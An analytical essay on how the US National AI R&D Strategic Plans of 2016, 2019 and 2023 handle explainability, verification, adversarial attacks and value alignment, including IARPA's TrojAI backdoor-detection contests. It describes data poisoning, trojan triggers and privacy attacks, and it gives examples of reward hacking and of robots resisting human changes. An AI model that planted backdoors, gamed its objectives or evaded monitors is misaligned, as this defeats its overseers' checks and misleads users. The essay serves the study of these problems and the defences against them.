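# AI Safety, Value Alignment and Trustworthiness in the US National AI R&D Strategic Plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

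## The three plans, who wrote them and what they can do

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the US government's priorities for the AI research it funds. The Obama administration published the original in October 2016, the first Trump administration updated it in June 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in May 2023. Each edition consists mainly of a numbered list of "strategies", and the fourth is headed "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems" in all three.

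Strategy 4 sets out what the government wants from researchers who work on making AI safe. In 2016 it covered explainability (how well users can get an explanation of a system's results), ways of checking that a system works as intended, defence against attack, and value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. By 2023 the research agenda on value alignment was gone, although that year's plan explicitly named existential risk. How much to read into this change depends on what kind of document the plan is and how much text each edition kept from the previous one.

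### Purpose and limits

In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the White House's National Science and Technology Council argued for federal research funding on public-goods grounds. It assumed that industry would keep increasing its spending on AI but would still neglect some important areas because of "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". A firm that pays for a better way of testing learning systems shares the benefit with every competitor who reads the published method, so it has a reason to spend less than the work is worth to society. The council added that many long-term problems offer no clear near-term profit, and concluded that federal money should go to long-term research and to fields outside the consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and national security. It counted safety among the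 neglected areas and called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance a "critical gap".

The drafters presented industry's neglect as an assumption, which is more convincing for some parts of Strategy 4 than for others. Companies have little commercial reason to study how to contain a machine that rewrites its own software, but those with paying customers have their own reasons to keep attackers out.

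In 2015 the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research and development. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* does not allocate that money or any later sum. Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, wrote in his cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's 2019 edition that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments" and provides only "an expectation for the overall portfolio". Each agency still chooses its own projects, within its mission, legal powers and budget, and the hope is that those choices together will resemble the plan.

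The plan also does not regulate anyone. According to the introduction to the 2019 update, it does not "describe or recommend policy or regulatory actions" on the governance or deployment of AI. The 2016 plan likewise excluded policy on the research or use of AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) left questions of regulation and governance to separate publications. These included a White House statement of principles called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

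This matters for reading Strategy 4, which often uses the word "must", as in the statement that researchers "must develop systems that are transparent". That statement sets a research goal and doesn't bind anyone as a regulation would. A company that ignores it and sells an opaque system has broken no rule, and an agency that funds no work on transparency has only departed from an expectation.

Two related documents carry more force than the plans. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which told the heads of agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals, "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions". By the time of the 2023 plan, the White House budget and science offices had issued a joint memorandum asking agencies to favour trustworthy AI, among other technologies, in their budgets for fiscal year 2024. Both documents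 address AI research broadly, so an agency could satisfy either one without funding any particular item in Strategy 4.

It is hard to tell from the plan itself whether it has changed what agencies fund. The 2019 edition has sidebars listing programmes begun since 2016 in support of each strategy, and the list for Strategy 4 includes substantial funding for research on attacks against AI. But the sidebars show only that the programmes came after the plan and matched its aims, and the agencies might have started them anyway.

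### The drafters

Three bodies had a role in every edition. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, is the White House office that advises the president on science. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the forum where departments and agencies coordinate their science policy. OSTP manages it, according to NITRD's budget supplement for 2026. NITRD (Networking and Information Technology Research and Development) is the programme that coordinates federal computing research across agencies. It grew out of the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, and an NSTC subcommittee guides it.

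In May 2016 the White House announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI. On June 15 that subcommittee directed the NITRD subcommittee to produce a plan, and NITRD released the first edition four months later, on October 12. A task force wrote it, co-chaired by Lynne Parker, who ran the National Science Foundation's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, and Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other ten members came from agencies including the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many of the people who set the priorities therefore worked for agencies that would fund the research.

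The 2019 update is formally a report by the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a more senior NSTC body made up of the heads of the departments and agencies mainly responsible for federal AI research. The committee began the revision in September 2018 with a call for public comments, which it then reviewed with the subcommittee on machine learning and AI and a NITRD working group of programme managers and technical experts.

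The 2023 update also carries the Select Committee's name, and it credits a writing team of 27 officials. Ten of them worked at NIST, which had published its AI Risk Management Framework that January. The people closest to the framework were therefore involved in writing the update, though we can't tell from the team list who wrote which parts. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD, Nikunj Oza of NASA, Craig Schlenoff of NIST and David Kuehn of the Department of Transportation were on the 2023 team and had also worked on the 2016 plan as members, staff or contributors.

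### The duty to keep a plan

The first two editions were written because the White House at the time wanted them. Congress made the plan a legal requirement in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, according to the U.S. Code's chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*, requires the director of OSTP, acting through the NSTC, to establish or designate an interagency committee. The committee had two years after the Act became law to develop a strategic plan for AI, and must update it at least every three years.

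The Act also requires the plan to set "goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating the agencies' work under seven headings, which range from long-term funding and shared datasets to workforce training. One heading is research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". This is the Act's only safety requirement for the plan. Congress left the committee to decide what kind of safety research to include, so the committee was free to drop value alignment in 2023 and would be free to bring it back.

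A separate paragraph of the Act requires the committee to propose a coordinated budget to the Office of Management and Budget each year. The committee must also report annually to Congress on spending, but the Act requires a breakdown by department (Commerce, Defense, Energy and so on), not by research topic. The committee can therefore meet the requirement without disclosing how much went to the subjects of Strategy 4. The closest thing to a check is an advisory committee of outside experts, whose duties include advising the president on whether federal AI work adequately addresses safety and security.

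The government has not kept closely to the timetable. The two-year deadline passed on January 1, 2023, but the 2023 update did not appear until May. If the three-year interval runs from then, the next edition was due in May 2026. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), OSTP sought views in the spring of 2025 on how to rewrite the 2023 text, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a new edition that July. No new edition appears to have come out by December 2026, so the 2023 update remains the latest statement of federal research priorities and, on that reading of the Act, its replacement is overdue.

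### Nine strategies and layered texts

The 2016 plan had seven strategies. The 2019 update added an eighth, after many commenters asked for closer work with the private sector, and the 2023 update added a ninth. In short form they are:

1. long-term investment in AI research
2. methods for collaboration between people and AI systems
3. the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. the safety and security of AI systems
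5. shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
6. standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. the needs of the AI research workforce
8. partnerships between government and the private sector (from 2019)
9. international collaboration in AI research (from 2023)

The 2016 and 2019 plans both state that the strategies are not numbered by importance. The diagram in those editions places Strategy 4 in a bottom row of "foundations" that support all other AI research. The strategies also overlap. For example, the executive summary of the 2023 update puts explainability under Strategy 3, and its Strategy 1 includes a call for techniques to interpret the outputs of large general-purpose models. A topic missing from Strategy 4 in one edition may therefore have moved to another strategy.

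The editions also share text, which is a more serious problem for anyone comparing them. The 2019 update is the 2016 plan with additions. For each of the original seven strategies, the drafters put a shaded box marked "2019 Update" at the top and reprinted the 2016 wording below it. Strategy 4 takes up pages 27 to 30 of the 2016 plan and pages 23 to 26 of the 2019 update. In the update, the new material, titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems", fills page 23 and a good part of page 24. The rest of Strategy 4, including the passage on value alignment, dates from the Obama administration.

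So a sentence in the lower part of the 2019 text is weak evidence of what anyone thought in 2019, since it shows only that the drafters chose not to remove it. They endorsed the old text in general terms, as "observations and context that remain important today", but warned that some details might be out of date. Even Kratsios's remark about research agendas was carried over from the 2016 plan, where the opening letter has nearly the same sentence.

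The reprint also differs slightly from the original. The drafters acknowledged "minor edits" to the section that introduces the strategies but did not mark them. They changed the "some risks" presented by AI to "some societal risks", and added "on their own" to the description of areas that industry was "unlikely to address". The second change slightly softens the 2016 wording, which suits an edition with a new strategy on partnerships. The drafters also left out a box in Strategy 4 about NASA software that predicts equipment failures. None of these changes alters the research agenda, but readers must compare the 2019 text with the 2016 original to establish what the 2019 drafters inherited.

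The 2023 update poses a different difficulty, because it does not mark which sentences are old and which are new. It drops the shaded boxes and reworks each strategy into a single continuous text. Strategy 4 shrinks to pages 16 and 17, with two subheadings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", instead of the earlier five. The Council says the update "includes relevant text from the 2016 and 2019" plans. For example, the passage on machine perception in Strategy 1 still opens with the 2016 sentence that perception is "an intelligent system's window into the world". A few lines later, the 2016 requirement that sensors work "at longer distances with higher resolution" becomes "at long distances with high fidelity", followed by a remark about privacy that is not in the 2016 passage.

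Omissions therefore carry different weight in the two updates. The 2019 update kept nearly everything by default, so we can infer little about the drafters' views from a passage's survival there. In 2023 the drafters had to choose which older passages were still relevant, and they chose to leave out the ones that are missing. But Strategy 4 had to fit into about half its former space, so they may have cut a paragraph either to save room or because they had changed their minds.

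## Explainability, verification and security against attack

The 2016 plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, gives four reasons why an AI system might turn out to be unsafe:

- Complex and uncertain environments: a system may face more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
- Emergent behaviour: a system that keeps learning after its release may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict.
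- Goal misspecification: the goals in the program may differ from the ones the programmer had in mind.
- Human-machine interactions: people respond to a system in different ways, and their responses can affect its safety.

The 2016 plan credited its list of four hazards to a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's work on autonomous systems. All four can arise without an attacker, although Strategy 4 also covers security. The 2019 update reprinted the list. The 2023 update left it out and attributed the risks of AI to growing complexity, fast-changing technology and the need for large amounts of data.

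Better methods for checking systems would help with the first two hazards, and clearer explanations would help with the fourth. Goal misspecification is mainly a value alignment problem.

### Explainability

The 2016 plan uses medicine to show why opaque systems are a problem. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, usually gives users a result without reasons, and a doctor needs reasons to justify a diagnosis or a treatment.

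NITRD describes a system of this kind elsewhere in the plan. In a 2016 competition, programs searched images of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. The best program had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 3.5% for a pathologist who reviewed the same images. Combining their judgements lowered the rate to 0.5%, which was possible only because the program and the pathologist made different mistakes. Where they disagreed, a pathologist would want to know why.

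A decision tree reaches a result through a series of questions, such as whether cell nuclei exceed a certain size, so anyone can trace the answers that led to it. A deep network combines pixel values using millions of learned numbers, few of which a person can interpret. But the plan notes that methods such as decision trees are "generally less accurate". It calls on researchers to overcome this trade-off by building systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results".

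All three plans discuss explainability under both Strategy 3, on ethics, and Strategy 4. The 2016 plan includes it in Strategy 3 because people can examine a transparent system for bias. In the 2019 plan, Strategy 4 refers readers to Strategy 3 on the subject. The 2023 plan covers explainability mainly in Strategy 3, with only brief references in Strategy 4, such as a call for research on trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy.

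The 2023 plan also separates two problems that the earlier Strategy 4 text combines. The National Science and Technology Council described explaining a deep learning model as a difficult technical problem, and added that users must be able to "make sense of system behavior in context", which it called interpretability. For example, a program might solve part of the technical problem by highlighting the cells that most affected its result, but a pathologist with a minute for each slide may still misread the highlighting, and a patient may need a different explanation. The Council therefore called for research on communication as well as algorithms, and cited evidence that people overestimate how well others understand them.

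The 2019 update lists DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) among the programmes that agencies had started since the 2016 plan. But DARPA formulated XAI in 2015 and began its four years of research in 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). So the plan can't have been the original reason for XAI. XAI may even have influenced the plan, since DARPA had a member on the 2016 task force. The other programmes discussed below began after the plan came out, so it may have prompted them.

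David Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including why it did one thing and not another, when it fails and how to correct an error. Matt Turek's DARPA slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, described three approaches to this. Some teams built models with a more understandable structure, and others changed deep networks so that they learned more explainable features. A third approach was to treat the model as a closed box and experiment on it to infer a simpler approximation. This falls short of the "intrinsic" explanation that the 2016 drafters wanted, because the approximation may not match how the model actually works.

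Turek also charted the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. He labelled the chart "notional", so it illustrates a belief rather than measurements. One of the programme's results suggests that the trade-off is not strict. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and to correct it if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

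In another XAI project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a program that detects collapsed lungs in medical images. The program justified each result by showing training examples, which an algorithm chose for how well they would teach the user. Radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could identify the condition. This suggests that the radiologists learned from the explanations how the program behaved, which would help them notice when to overrule it, but it doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

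XAI's user studies had 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Turek, people preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings.

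The finding on preference is the weakest evidence of whether an explanation is good. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an AI assistant to teach people chess concepts and found that most explanations increased user satisfaction, regardless of their quality or correctness. A hospital that asked its pathologists only whether they liked a program's explanations could therefore approve misleading ones.

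### Verification and validation

NITRD's 2016 plan distinguishes verification, which "establishes that a system meets formal specifications", from validation, which establishes that it meets the user's operational needs. Suppose that a hospital's contract for the lymph-node program required an error rate below 8% on the competition images. The winning program, with an error rate of 7.5%, would pass verification, but validation would depend on how the hospital meant to use it. Replacing the pathologist with the program would more than double the error rate, while using it as a second opinion might cut the rate sharply. The 0.5% figure came from combining the program's predictions with the pathologist's, so the hospital would still have to check how its own staff worked with the program.

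The plan also called for new methods of assessment, diagnosis and repair. For the hospital's lymph-node program, assessment might mean noticing that errors had risen since March, diagnosis might mean tracing them to a new scanner that renders colours differently, and repair might mean retraining the program on images from that scanner. The plan said that systems that run alone for long periods might have to do all three themselves. The lymph-node program would be capable of some self-assessment if it could recognise an unfamiliar kind of image and pass it to a person.

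In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council extended these checks to the system's whole life, from design and data collection to deployment and monitoring. It warned that the phrase "safety by design" might give the "incorrect notion" that safety concerns only designers. The scanner example shows why that notion is wrong, since the program's design had no faults when the hospital bought it.

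The 2019 plan also called for new techniques of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. The aim was to show that a system does "exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". This is only partly possible for a diagnostic program. Engineers could try to prove that small changes in brightness never alter a diagnosis, because they can state that requirement exactly. But nobody can define exactly what cancer looks like in an image, so no such proof can show that the diagnoses are right.

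The 2019 plan says that systems handling large volumes of data may need very low rates of false alarms and missed cases. A laboratory that screened 100,000 healthy samples a year with a false-alarm rate of 1% would send 1,000 of them for unnecessary review. The plan also says that a larger system inherits the weaknesses of any AI inside it.

In the 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council asked "what level of testing is sufficient" before deployment when a system is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, or when nobody can fully explain it. Part of the answer is statistical. If a program has a true error rate of p, the chance that it gets all n randomly chosen cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So a tester who sees no errors in 3,000 such cases can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

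Confidence gained from testing applies only to cases like those tested. A new scanner or a software update weakens it, and a program that words its reports differently each time needs repeated tests on the same case. With an explainable system, testers could examine the reasoning and judge whether it would hold up elsewhere, but without explanations they must rely mostly on more tests. The 2023 plan does not propose a threshold for sufficient testing. It calls for methods that scale to larger models, and for ways to check each part of a combined system as well as the whole. It also carries forward the interest in formal methods, including programming languages and compilers that would make AI more robust.

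The 2023 plan says that "Safety by Design", a phrase the 2019 plan had warned about, must be "an important part of the AI R&D portfolio". This statement directly follows a repetition of the 2019 plan's demand for checks at every stage of the life cycle. The 2019 plan had used almost the same words about the portfolio to argue against relying on the design stage. The change is therefore mostly in the label, though a reader who sees only the label could still make the mistake that the 2019 plan described.

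### Security against attack

A program that passes all these tests may still fail if someone deliberately attacks it. In 2016 NITRD named adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and defences against them, as a key research area. It gave three examples of attacks: contaminating training data, modifying algorithms, and making small changes to an object that stop a system from identifying it, such as wearing prosthetics to fool facial recognition.

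The National Science and Technology Council organised the 2019 material around what an attacker can make a system do:

- It can do the wrong thing. An attacker might alter a few pixels in an image of a lymph node so that the program misses a tumour that a pathologist would still see.
- It can learn the wrong thing. An attacker might add training images in which a small mark always goes with the label "healthy".
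- It can reveal the wrong thing. An attacker might question the finished program until its answers disclose information about the patients in its training data.

The plan states that technical solutions "remain elusive". It calls for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker, a higher standard than defeating known attacks.

In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council added red teaming to the plan, in which trusted partners act as attackers and try to compromise a system. It also described a supply chain risk. Developers rely on only a few tools to build and deploy AI, so tampering with one could compromise many systems at once. The Council also noted that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed.

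The 2019 update lists three research programmes on attacks, and each roughly matches one of the three kinds of failure. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt mainly with systems that do the wrong thing. When announcing it, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software had read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected against specific, predefined attacks, and GARD was meant to produce more general defences. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, attacks were becoming more effective against defences and required less knowledge of the target.

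GARD's clearest product is the testbed, datasets and software that DARPA (2021) released so that other researchers could test their own defences. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted Matt Turek as saying that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He also told ClearanceJobs (2024) that DARPA had created new algorithms, some with Google researchers. DARPA does not appear to have published a final report with measured results, so it is hard to tell how close GARD came to a general defence.

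Even less information is available about Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in December 2018. It dealt with two attacks on privacy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2018) explained that model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct training data, such as a recognisable feature of someone's face. Membership inference is used to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. For the lymph-node program, that could reveal that a named person had been a cancer patient. IARPA wanted models that would withstand both attacks, according to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019), but it does not appear to have published any results.

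IARPA's other programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), is much better documented. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as the mark in the poisoned training images. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes a series of contests that began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. NIST trained many models and planted trojans in some of them. Research teams submitted detection software without seeing the test models, and NIST ran it on isolated machines and published the scores. This blind design makes the results more convincing than a team's tests of its own detector on its own models.

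Two kinds of detector emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's learned numbers. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. If adding the same tiny mark made a model label nearly every tumour image "healthy", a tester would have good reason to suspect a trojan. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, although it needs far more computation.

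Detectors that scored well did not always do so on weaker trojans, whose triggers work less reliably. NIST scored detectors on a scale where 1.0 means that they separate trojaned from clean models perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, the median drop in score on weaker trojans was under 0.05. Weaker trojans still matter because an attacker who can try many times may accept a trigger that works only sometimes.

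The teams also found trojans that nobody had planted. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. These accidental weaknesses caused false alarms because detectors can't easily distinguish sabotage from poor training. Explanation tools may help. Turek reported that in a joint XAI-TrojAI project, a person using such a tool identified poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The project also showed that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they didn't need the exact trigger.

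TrojAI's results make the 2023 question about sufficient testing harder to answer. A trojan does nothing during ordinary tests, so the 3,000 correct diagnoses in the earlier calculation would not show whether a model had one unless the tests happened to include its trigger. If a language model had a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a red team trying to guess a three-word trigger might have to search up to 27 trillion possibilities.

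Reese and colleagues wrote that removing a detected trojan completely, without damaging the model's normal performance, is an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. They concluded that the variety of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. They advised organisations to combine several safeguards, including careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, red teams, filters during use and continuous monitoring. They also listed models with more than seven billion parameters, the learned numbers inside a network, among the areas that TrojAI had covered only partly or not at all.

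## Long-term safety and value alignment

Testing does little to prevent goal misspecification, because testers check a system against its stated goal, which in these cases is wrong. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) use a textbook's example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot repeatedly empties its dirt container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. If the floor has 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once collects 50 grams, while one that dumps the dirt and cleans it up nine more times collects a total of 500 grams.

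This robot vacuum would pass verification. Russell and colleagues called a design verified if it has a proof of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what anyone wanted. The vacuum's fault is in ψ, which should have required a clean floor. Verification could not have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

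Rewriting the requirement helps only up to a point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office robot that earns a reward when the office is free of mess. The robot might disable its vision to avoid finding any mess, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The paper calls this reward hacking. The 2023 plan uses the term specification gaming for meeting a numerical target without doing the task it was meant to measure.

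A badly specified goal can also cause damage even when the system doesn't game it. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its goal doesn't mention the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything in the building. They could instead penalise any change to the room, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then resist changes made by people too.

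### The 2016 research agenda

"Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", the last part of Strategy 4 in the 2016 plan, is two sentences long. The National Science and Technology Council first said that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software substantially modifies itself without human programmers. Each version might then be better than the last at writing its successor. This would undermine the checks described in the previous section, because the system might replace the tested version within a week. The Council then listed four things for researchers to develop, explaining each in a clause at most.

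Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system's behaviour stays consistent with "the original goals of human designers". If the vacuum rewrote its route planner and then started emptying its container onto the carpet, a monitor could detect the change and stop the vacuum. But the monitor needs a record of what the designers wanted. If that record is the instruction to clean up as much dirt as possible, the monitor will not flag this behaviour. The monitor also has to be protected from the system, which could otherwise alter it in the next rewrite.

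Confinement strategies would prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. Without them, an evaluation could cause the harm it was meant to detect. However, a sealed test environment differs from the outside world, so a system that behaves well in confinement could still fail on release. Amodei and colleagues warned that, for the same reason, strategies a robot learned for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

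Value learning means that a system infers its users' values, goals or intentions, so that nobody has to write them all down. It is the only item on the list that deals directly with goal misspecification. A robot vacuum, for example, could observe that its owner never tips dirt onto the floor. If she also left crumbs under the table for a week, it would have to work out whether she liked them there or was busy. Amodei and colleagues discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version of value learning in which a machine and a person work together towards the person's goals. They judged that practical systems were still a long way from modelling people well enough to avoid unwanted side effects in general.

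The last item, value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification", covers a system that starts with good goals and loses them while rewriting itself. Russell and colleagues explained why this resistance is hard to prove. Suppose a program will accept a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the old one must first establish that those proofs are trustworthy. If both use the same rules of reasoning, the old version must in effect prove that its own rules are trustworthy. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which rules out the obvious method but not every method.

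The four items can also conflict. Self-monitoring refers to the designers' goals and value learning to the users', and these can differ, as when a company designs a product to hold people's attention longer than they would like. A framework that resists modification would preserve mistaken goals as well as good ones, so researchers would need to get the values right before making them permanent.

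### Where the agenda came from

The Council attached no references to the four items, but a footnote to Strategy 4's general call for safety research cites four works whose contents suggest where the items came from. The closest match is *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that covers confinement, value learning and formal verification among many other proposals. Russell and colleagues supplied the problem of verifying systems that modify themselves, in a paper that was also the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They argued that a non-negligible chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks is enough to justify a modest investment in such research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

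The other two works fit the subsection less well. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), doubted its premise. They thought that runaway self-improvement ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of computation, although they allowed that systems might still make large jumps by redesigning themselves. Amodei and colleagues argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it speculative and imprecise. They proposed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once:

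- avoiding harmful side effects
- avoiding reward hacking
- overseeing a system when checking its work is expensive
- exploring safely while learning
- coping with conditions that differ from those in training

None of the five appears by name in the 2016 subsection. The Council cited the practical agenda but centered its long-term list on self-modifying software, which no one had built. Critics could therefore call the list speculative, which may have made it easier to drop later.

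The White House was cautious about basing policy on long-term concerns. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a research institute that works on the safety of advanced AI, quotes the report that accompanied the 2016 plan. In that report, the Council's Committee on Technology concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The committee favoured tackling present risks to security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The four items are consistent with this position because they call for research and impose no restrictions.

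### Ethical architectures

Strategy 3 of the 2016 plan approached a similar problem from the side of law and ethics. Its drafters wanted algorithms that verifiably conform to "existing laws, social norms and ethics", and described three ways of building them. Take a self-driving car that could save time by crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist:

- A separate monitor agent would review each action that the driving software proposed and veto this one as illegal.
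- Safety engineering would leave moral reasoning out and design the car so that its behaviour stays within safe limits. The drafters cited a paper by Yampolskiy with the subtitle "Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach".
- Logical constraints would define a set of permitted actions, and the software could choose only from that set.

All three depend on someone stating the rules precisely, and the drafters acknowledged that people usually state ethical principles vaguely. It is easy to program a self-driving car not to cross solid lines, but the car should probably cross one to avoid hitting a child. For such cases, the drafters proposed training AI on examples of difficult moral choices, each labelled with a judgement. Developers now do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of answers.

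The monitor agent resembles the self-monitoring architecture in Strategy 4, but it checks behaviour against law and ethics rather than the designers' goals. For example, a car could behave exactly as its designers intended and still break the law.

### The 2019 additions

The 2019 update reprinted the subsection and the passage on ethical architectures word for word. It corrected the footnote, which in 2016 had reduced Sotala's name to the initials "K. S." and misspelled Yampolskiy. The update's new passages are better evidence of the drafters' priorities than the reprinted text.

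In those passages, the National Science and Technology Council asked for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and wanted them to scale with the technology's capability and complexity. It also wanted new metrics, control frameworks and benchmarks for "increasingly powerful systems". Containment is close to the confinement described in the 2016 plan, but the request went further because it no longer depended on software that rewrites itself. It would apply to any system powerful enough to be dangerous during a test.

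The Council added that human evaluators' understanding should define safety metrics. This keeps the results intelligible to policymakers and the public, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for scale. If a system writes a million lines of code in a night, evaluators can understand only a sample of it, and a metric limited to what they understand may miss faults.

New text in Strategy 2, which covers collaboration between people and AI, described designing "human-AI ethics and value alignment into systems" as an open research area. When the government asked for comments on the next edition, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) quoted this sentence with approval but credited it to the 2016 plan, which does not contain it. The institute also asked "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" It argued that a system that supports one person needs a fundamentally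 different design from one that supports society as a whole.

The 2016 agenda does not answer that question. Its definition of value learning mentions "users", so a system that perfectly learned what a social media company wanted would meet the definition even if it promoted extremist content to keep people on the site. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raised the promotion of such content as one of several harms. It also wanted safety research to keep up with the technology, and noted that some methods might carry over to more advanced systems while others would need adapting.

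### What replaced the agenda in 2023

The 2023 update has no subsection on value alignment. Confinement, value learning and provably stable value frameworks are all missing, and so is the passage on ethical architectures. In their place, "Building Safe AI" ends with a short paragraph on long-term risks. The National Science and Technology Council named three:

- "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and artificial general intelligence means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
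- the "deep entangling" of AI in all parts of daily life, which might cause large-scale social or environmental problems that nobody can yet predict
- specification gaming

The Council ended the paragraph by stating that these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", but didn't specify what research. It came closest to a specific request under "Securing AI", where it listed "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" among the open questions of AI security. A researcher could build a project on that phrase, but the Council didn't define it or explain why it belonged with attacks and defences.

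Strategy 3 does use the word "aligned", but "values-aligned" design there means protecting social values such as privacy, equity and accountability through both technical and policy choices. For the robot vacuum, value learning would mean working out how clean its owner wants the floor. Values-aligned design would also cover who can see the images from its camera, whether disabled people can operate it and who is responsible for the damage if it starts a fire. The Council extended this approach to institutions. It suggested that review boards might steer researchers away from work that is likely to cause harm and has no clear benefit, and that the public should have more say in how organisations use AI.

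This partly addresses the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's question, because it brings in people other than the user. However, the Council received more than 60 responses, and nothing in the text links the change to the Institute's. Values-aligned design also does not replace the older agenda, because a company could consult the public and protect everyone's privacy but still train a system that meets its target in ways nobody intended.

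There is a good case that the 2023 plan demoted long-term safety. A funding official could have turned the 2016 plan's "confinement strategies" into a call for proposals, whereas the 2023 plan's "additional research" gives no starting point. Yet the 2023 plan is also more open about the danger. The 2016 subsection does not mention any harm that self-modifying systems might cause, while the 2023 text names the worst outcome and does not attribute it to self-modification alone.

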